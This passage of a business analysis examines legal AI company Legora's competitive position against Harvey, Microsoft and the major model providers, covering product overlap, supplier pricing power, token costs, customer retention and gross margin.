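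Harvey is also expanding in Legora's home region. In July, Colliander (2026) reported in *Svenska Legora utmanas av amerikanska jätten på hemmaplan* that Harvey planned to double its European staff during 2026 and expected Europe to provide 35% of its growth.

Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis own databases that lawyers already pay for, and both now offer AI on top. But they depend on some of the same technology companies as Legora. LexisNexis promotes Protégé for getting legal answers without leaving Microsoft's applications. Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel runs on Claude, and Claude can also use CoCounsel as a tool, according to the business site Entrepreneur Loop's *OpenAI Hires Ironclad Co-Founder Jason Boehmig as Tech Giant Moves Into Legaltech*.

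Microsoft's advantage is that lawyers already work in Word. *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that Copilot for Legal has more than 20 skills, including checking a contract against a playbook and comparing terms across many agreements. Legora also sells tools for both of these tasks. Microsoft also planned a preview of a Word feature for moving between defined terms and their definitions.

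There is little evidence yet of how much lawyers will use Microsoft's version. In six months of early access, more than 1,800 people used its predecessor, Legal Agent, to generate nearly 100,000 edits, and kept about seven in ten. That is about 55 edits each, or two a week, though many users probably joined partway through. The large firm Clyde & Co has decided to give everyone a premium Copilot licence, so its lawyers will have Microsoft's legal tools whether or not the firm also buys Legora.

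Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell similar packages of legal skills and connections to other software. Anthropic's Claude for Legal started with 12 plug-ins for different areas of law and 20 connectors, including one to Harvey, according to *Legal AI* (2026) by the investment firm Activant Capital. Google's product was still in preview in late August, with no public price (TechRadar's *Google unveils Gemini AI plans specifically for legal and finance workers*). OpenAI launched its product three weeks later (Riley's *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*, 2026).

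Legora also competes with many smaller companies. Harvey's chief executive, Winston Weinberg, was asked whether clients were choosing between Harvey and Legora and replied "And like 30 others", according to Newcomer's *Harvey & Legora in a Land-Grab Race for Dominance of Legal AI*. Most of the smaller companies specialise in one kind of work, such as personal injury claims, but Lexroom, from Milan, specialises in continental European law. Colliander reports that Lexroom serves more than 8,000 law firms, over three times Legora's total number of customers, although it had raised only about $73 million. Its customers are presumably much smaller on average than Legora's.

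### The two Intakes

On 14 October 2026 Harvey and Legora both announced products called Intake, according to Law360's *Harvey And Legora Debut Rival 'Intake' Tools On Same Day*. The products handle requests that employees send to their company's legal department, such as a salesperson asking whether she can sign a customer's confidentiality agreement.

LawFuel's *Harvey and Legora Launch the Same Product, Under the Same Name* (2026) describes how each works. Legora's agent asks for missing information, opens a task the department can track and drafts a reply from its playbooks. A lawyer reviews the draft before it is sent. Harvey's product gathers the background, runs an agent the department has approved and brings in a lawyer when the request needs one. Legora's product was already running in the messaging service Slack, while Harvey's was due to open for early access that month. Harvey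 lets employees follow their requests without a paid licence.

Both companies probably heard the same requests from in-house lawyers and could build their Intake products with the same models. Neither could have built its version in response to the other's announcement. For Legora's investors, this is hardly better than if the rival had copied Legora, because Legora still had almost no time to sell the idea before its main rival announced it too. One version may still work much better than the other, but it is impossible to tell from the announcements.

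Legal AI companies can quickly turn a supplier's new capability into a product. In June 2025 Harvey launched a research tool one day after OpenAI released the underlying technology to developers (Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Launches Deep Research For Legal* (2025)). Harvey presumably had early access, because a day is too short to build and test such a tool. But other developers could start work on something similar from the day of OpenAI's release.

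### Legora inside Microsoft's software

In November, Legora extended its work with Microsoft. An employee can now send a legal request by tagging Legora in Teams or writing to a shared Outlook mailbox (Colliander, 2026, *Legora går djupare in hos Microsoft*). Legora's agent can also search a lawyer's email, attachments and calendar for background to a request. A feature that checks contracts against policies and earlier documents in Microsoft's SharePoint was still in testing.

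The partnership with Microsoft makes Legora easier to use, but gives it little advantage over Harvey. Both companies are partners in Copilot for Legal, and Harvey had been available inside Microsoft 365 Copilot since June. Microsoft also competes with both companies. It released Legal Agent in April, after hiring the technical team of the British legal AI company Robin AI.

Individual features therefore seem easy to copy, often within months, but Word, Teams and the habits of their daily users are much harder to replicate. Legora needs access to those programs more than Microsoft needs Legora, so Microsoft would have the stronger position in a dispute over terms. Legora has some protection because its customers would complain if Microsoft cut it off, and because it also connects to Google's email, calendar and document storage.

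### Anthropic's entry and the fall in publishers' shares

Anthropic entered the legal market in early 2026 with a plug-in for Claude that reviewed documents, flagged risks and tracked compliance. The launch caused shares of several large legal data companies to fall sharply, according to Tech.eu's *Legora and Tandem Health CEOs reject Anthropic and OpenAI threat* (2026). Legal Geek's *AI game plans* dates the fall to February and says other technology stocks also fell.

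The plug-in reviews documents and flags risks, which is closer to Legora's business than to selling access to court decisions. Yet publishers' shares fell, while Legora sold shares in March at about 2.8 times the price of the previous October. One explanation is that publishers have billions of dollars in existing revenue to lose, while Legora was still winning most of its customers. Another is that the most optimistic investors set a private company's price. Legora's higher share price is therefore weak evidence that the plug-in did not threaten it.

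By May, Anthropic looked more like a partner to the publishers, because Claude for Legal connected to Westlaw and CoCounsel. Legal Geek suggests that investors were relieved. A connector lets a publisher keep selling its data to people who use Claude, but Thomson Reuters may find it harder to sell anything else to lawyers who work in Claude and rarely open Westlaw. Its revenue was still growing by about 5% a year in mid-2026, so its shares fell more from fear of future losses than from any loss of customers so far.

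### The argument that Legora is a thin layer

Critics call a product a "wrapper" if it adds little to a model that anyone can buy. Contrary Research's profile of Legora uses the term for the company's first product, a private alternative to ChatGPT that was better at searching documents. Legora has added a lot since then, but its suppliers could still hurt it in several ways.

Legora's suppliers could raise their prices. Legora would have to absorb the increase on fixed-price contracts until it could renegotiate them. It could charge more for work it bills by use, but it would risk losing customers to a cheaper rival.

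All three model companies now also sell directly to lawyers. LawFuel's *Harvey Gets Harvey Specter. Legora Gets a Judge and a Law* (2026) compares them to a landlord who wants the tenant's business too. When Legora runs a task on Claude, it pays Anthropic's price, which may include a profit. Anthropic pays only its own costs to run the same task, so it could charge a law firm less than Legora does and still make money.

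Finally, better models could make some of Legora's software unnecessary, as they did with Harvey's custom model. Harvey worked with OpenAI to train the model on case law, and OpenAI's *Harvey* presented it as a way to handle complex legal questions. Harvey later moved away from the model because general frontier models outperformed it, according to Sacra's *Harvey workflow-first legal AI*.

The same could happen to retrieval and other parts of Legora's product. A model that could cheaply read all 500 contracts in full, find the definition of "assign" and build its own spreadsheet would need much less help. It would still need permission to open the files, and the lawyers would need a convenient way to check the answers.

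In their essay for the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins reject the description of Harvey as a mere wrapper. But they say they don't know whether specialised legal AI can hold its position as the model companies enter the market. They think the most plausible outcome is that two or three platforms will share the top of the market. They had not used Harvey when they wrote the essay, so they discuss its strategy rather than judge its software.

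### What Junestrand and Accel reply

Junestrand owns part of Legora, and Accel led its March round, so both benefit if investors reject the thin-layer argument. In February, Junestrand told a conference that Legora did not feel "very threatened by the model providers", Tech.eu reported. He called Claude a "pocket lawyer" for one-off tasks and said it would draft an agreement to buy a company's shares poorly. He also doubted that a general product like Microsoft's Copilot could serve finance, tax and legal professionals equally well.

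Within eight months of those remarks, all four technology companies had announced products for lawyers. These may still be worse than Legora's, but Legora can no longer dismiss them as general tools not built for legal work.

Accel's *Our Investment in Legora* (2026) calls it short-sighted to treat complex legal products as wrappers around AI models, because they need context, data and supporting software that are hard to build. It compares law with programming, where better models allowed tools such as Cursor and Claude Code to spread rapidly. The comparison only half supports Accel's case, because while Cursor began as an independent product built on other companies' models, Claude Code belongs to Anthropic, a model company that became one of the main sellers of programming tools.

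Accel is also careless with at least one number. It says Legora grew its customer base more than fivefold in six months, to over 800. That would mean Legora had fewer than 160 customers in autumn 2025, but it had already reported 250 that May.

### Choice among models and falling prices

Junestrand's main answer to supplier power is that Legora can send each task to whichever model does it best. If one supplier raised its prices, Legora could move work to another. If all three American suppliers raised their prices, Legora could use a downloadable model, as Harvey did when it trained its own legal model on Kimi K3.

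Choosing among models is a good defense against price increases, but Harvey can do it too, and it doesn't stop the suppliers from selling to lawyers themselves.

Junestrand also writes that new models give customers better performance at lower cost, but the evidence on cost is mixed. The programmer Willison quotes Artificial Analysis, which found that GPT-6 Astra cost less than half as much per coding task as Claude Fable 5 for the same score. But at its highest setting, Astra cost about the same as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored only two points higher. These tests cover programming, so the results could differ for legal work.

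Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's prices start at $10 per million tokens read. At about 650 tokens a page, the 10,000 pages in the 500-contract review come to 6.5 million tokens, so reading everything once would cost $65. Reading each contract separately for each of the 20 questions would cost $1,300, before any discount for repeated text and not counting the answers.

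That cost is tiny compared with the $350,000 lawyers might charge to do the review by hand. But it is over 40% of a $3,000 yearly licence, and a busy lawyer might run several such reviews a year. Model costs therefore matter a lot to Legora even when they hardly matter to the client.

Growth in token use can also outweigh lower prices. Harvey's token use grew 14-fold in six months, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Increases Token Use 14X in Just 6 Months* (2026). Its ARR took about eight months to double, so it probably less than doubled in those six months. Even if revenue had doubled, the average price Harvey paid per token would have had to fall by 86% (1 − 2/14) to keep model costs at the same share of revenue. Some of the growth in token use may have come from cheap models, so it is unclear whether that share rose.

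### Firm knowledge and switching

Accel and Junestrand argue that a system holding a firm's precedents and methods is hard to replace. Junestrand told the February conference that Legora stored hundreds of millions of documents and mapped the connections between them. If this makes switching difficult, customers will probably choose one product and stay with it.

Some large firms contract with both Harvey and Legora and move licences between lawyers from one project to the next, according to Sacra. A firm that can do this does not depend heavily on either product. Its most important documents probably remain in a separate store such as iManage or NetDocuments, which many AI products can search.

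Having both products also makes it easier to drop one. If a firm has 200 licences for each and decides in 2027 that one product is enough, half its lawyers already know the one it keeps, and the firm has already checked that product's security. The firm might instead keep both and use each to bargain down the other's price. Both companies would then still count it as a customer, so adding their customer numbers together overstates how many firms use legal AI.

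Price may have helped Legora get into these firms. Sacra's *Lower-priced Legora wins firm pilots* puts its early price at about $250 per user a month, compared with about $1,200 for Harvey. Junestrand writes that Legora wins on product and service and does not cut its price to close a deal. Both could be true if $250 was Legora's standard price rather than a discount.

The best sign that customers stay is Legora's net revenue retention, which was 300% in 2025 according to a podcast page from the software company Pigment. This measure divides what a company's customers from a year ago pay now by what they paid then. At 300%, a group that paid $100 at the start of the year was paying $300 at the end, even after subtracting the revenue lost from customers who left.

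That is an excellent result, but it covers a small group. Legora's ARR was only about $3 million at the end of 2024, so those customers would have accounted for about $9 million of ARR by the end of 2025. The other $41 million or so of its estimated ARR came from customers who joined during 2025. Law firms often start with a small pilot, so early customers had a lot of room to increase their spending. The average also doesn't show how many customers left. If half of them left and the rest paid six times as much, retention would still be 300%.

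Junestrand's story of the US firm that wanted to switch to Legora shows that Legora can win customers who have another option. It also shows that a large firm will switch when a competitor offers something it needs, so Legora could lose customers the same way.

### Security and support

Strong security helps a company get through a law firm's approval process. The essay from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession treats security as one of Harvey's main advantages and quotes the line "Nobody gets fired for buying Harvey" from an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, which owns part of Harvey.

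The technology companies now make similar promises. *Introducing Gemini Enterprise for Legal* (Kurian, 2026) lists ethical walls and confidentiality among the reasons a good model is not enough for legal work. Kurian runs Google's cloud business, so he is both conceding that the software around a model matters and promoting Google's version of it.

Microsoft has another advantage because many of the documents are already in its systems, behind its access controls. Legora says its November features keep the existing permissions. If so, Legora relies partly on Microsoft's security, which Copilot for Legal can also use.

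Support is harder to copy quickly because it requires hiring people. Legora's 150 or so legal engineers make up about 15% of its staff. Roughly 10% of Harvey's staff are former lawyers who help customers use its software, according to Sacra. The model companies could hire such people too, and OpenAI has recruited a co-founder of Ironclad, which sells contract software. But they sell to every industry and may not want to send a former lawyer to each law firm.

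Support is the most expensive reply to the thin-layer argument, but it also has the best evidence, because Legora employs people to provide it and customers would lose their help by moving to a plain chatbot.

### Gross margin

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the service. For Legora, that cost includes payments for models. The following example uses invented figures:

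| Per $100 of revenue | Low model cost | High model cost |
|---|---|---|
| Payments for models | $20 | $50 |
| Gross margin before staff | 80% | 50% |
| Staff who work inside customers' teams | $15 | $15 |
| Gross margin after staff | 65% | 35% |

The $15 for staff is a rough guess at Legora's own cost. At $200,000 a year each, 150 legal engineers would cost $30 million, or 15% of $200 million in ARR. The example leaves out other direct costs, such as data storage and licences for legal databases.

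At a valuation of 44 times ARR, investors would pay 68 times yearly gross profit in the low-cost case and 126 times in the high-cost case. The high-cost company would need almost twice as much revenue to earn the same gross profit, so two companies with the same ARR and growth can be worth very different amounts.

A high model cost also makes the company more vulnerable to price increases by its suppliers. A 20% increase would reduce gross profit by 6% in the low-cost case, from $65 to $61, and by 29% in the high-cost case, from $35 to $25.

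Cheaper models would help Legora only if it could keep the savings. If model prices halved in the high-cost case, from $50 to $25, and Legora still charged $100, its gross profit would rise from $35 to $60. But if competition with Harvey forced it to charge $25 less, its gross profit would stay at $35.

Web searches find no published gross margin for Legora or Harvey. *Is Harvey Too Cheap?*, by the software vendor PointOne, puts the gross margins of many older software companies at 70% to 85% or more. With staff costs of $15 per $100 of revenue, Legora could reach 70% only if it spent no more than another $15 on models and had no other direct costs. It could still be a good business with a lower margin, but investors would have less reason to value it like an ordinary software company.

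PointOne also argues that AI tools may currently be priced well below their true cost, because companies throughout the industry are giving up profits to win customers. If model companies eventually need to make more money, Legora's costs could rise. This is one vendor's estimate, but it is a reason not to assume model prices will keep falling.

Even a published gross margin could be hard to compare with a rival's. A company might count its legal engineers as a direct cost of serving customers, or as a sales expense because they help win and keep contracts. In the low-cost example, counting them as a sales expense raises the gross margin from 65% to 80% without changing how much money the company makes.

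Consumption-based pricing lets Legora pass model costs on to law firms, which may pass them on to their clients. According to Artificial Lawyer, Harvey co-founder Gabe Pereyra thinks this could become more common, since firms already pass on the cost of other legal technology. Clients would then see the price of the AI on their bills and might ask why the same work costs less on Claude or Copilot.

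Gross margin also leaves out advertising and most of the cost of winning customers. Legora has hired the actor Jude Law for a campaign and signed sponsorship deals with the New York Yankees and Chelsea football club, while Harvey has Gabriel Macht, who played the lawyer Harvey Specter in the TV series *Suits*. LawFuel, citing the Financial Times, reports that unprompted visits to Legora's website rose by 900% in the month after the Jude Law advertisements. It is unknown how many of those visitors bought the software. Legora has to pay for the campaign from whatever gross profit it earns or from its investors' money.
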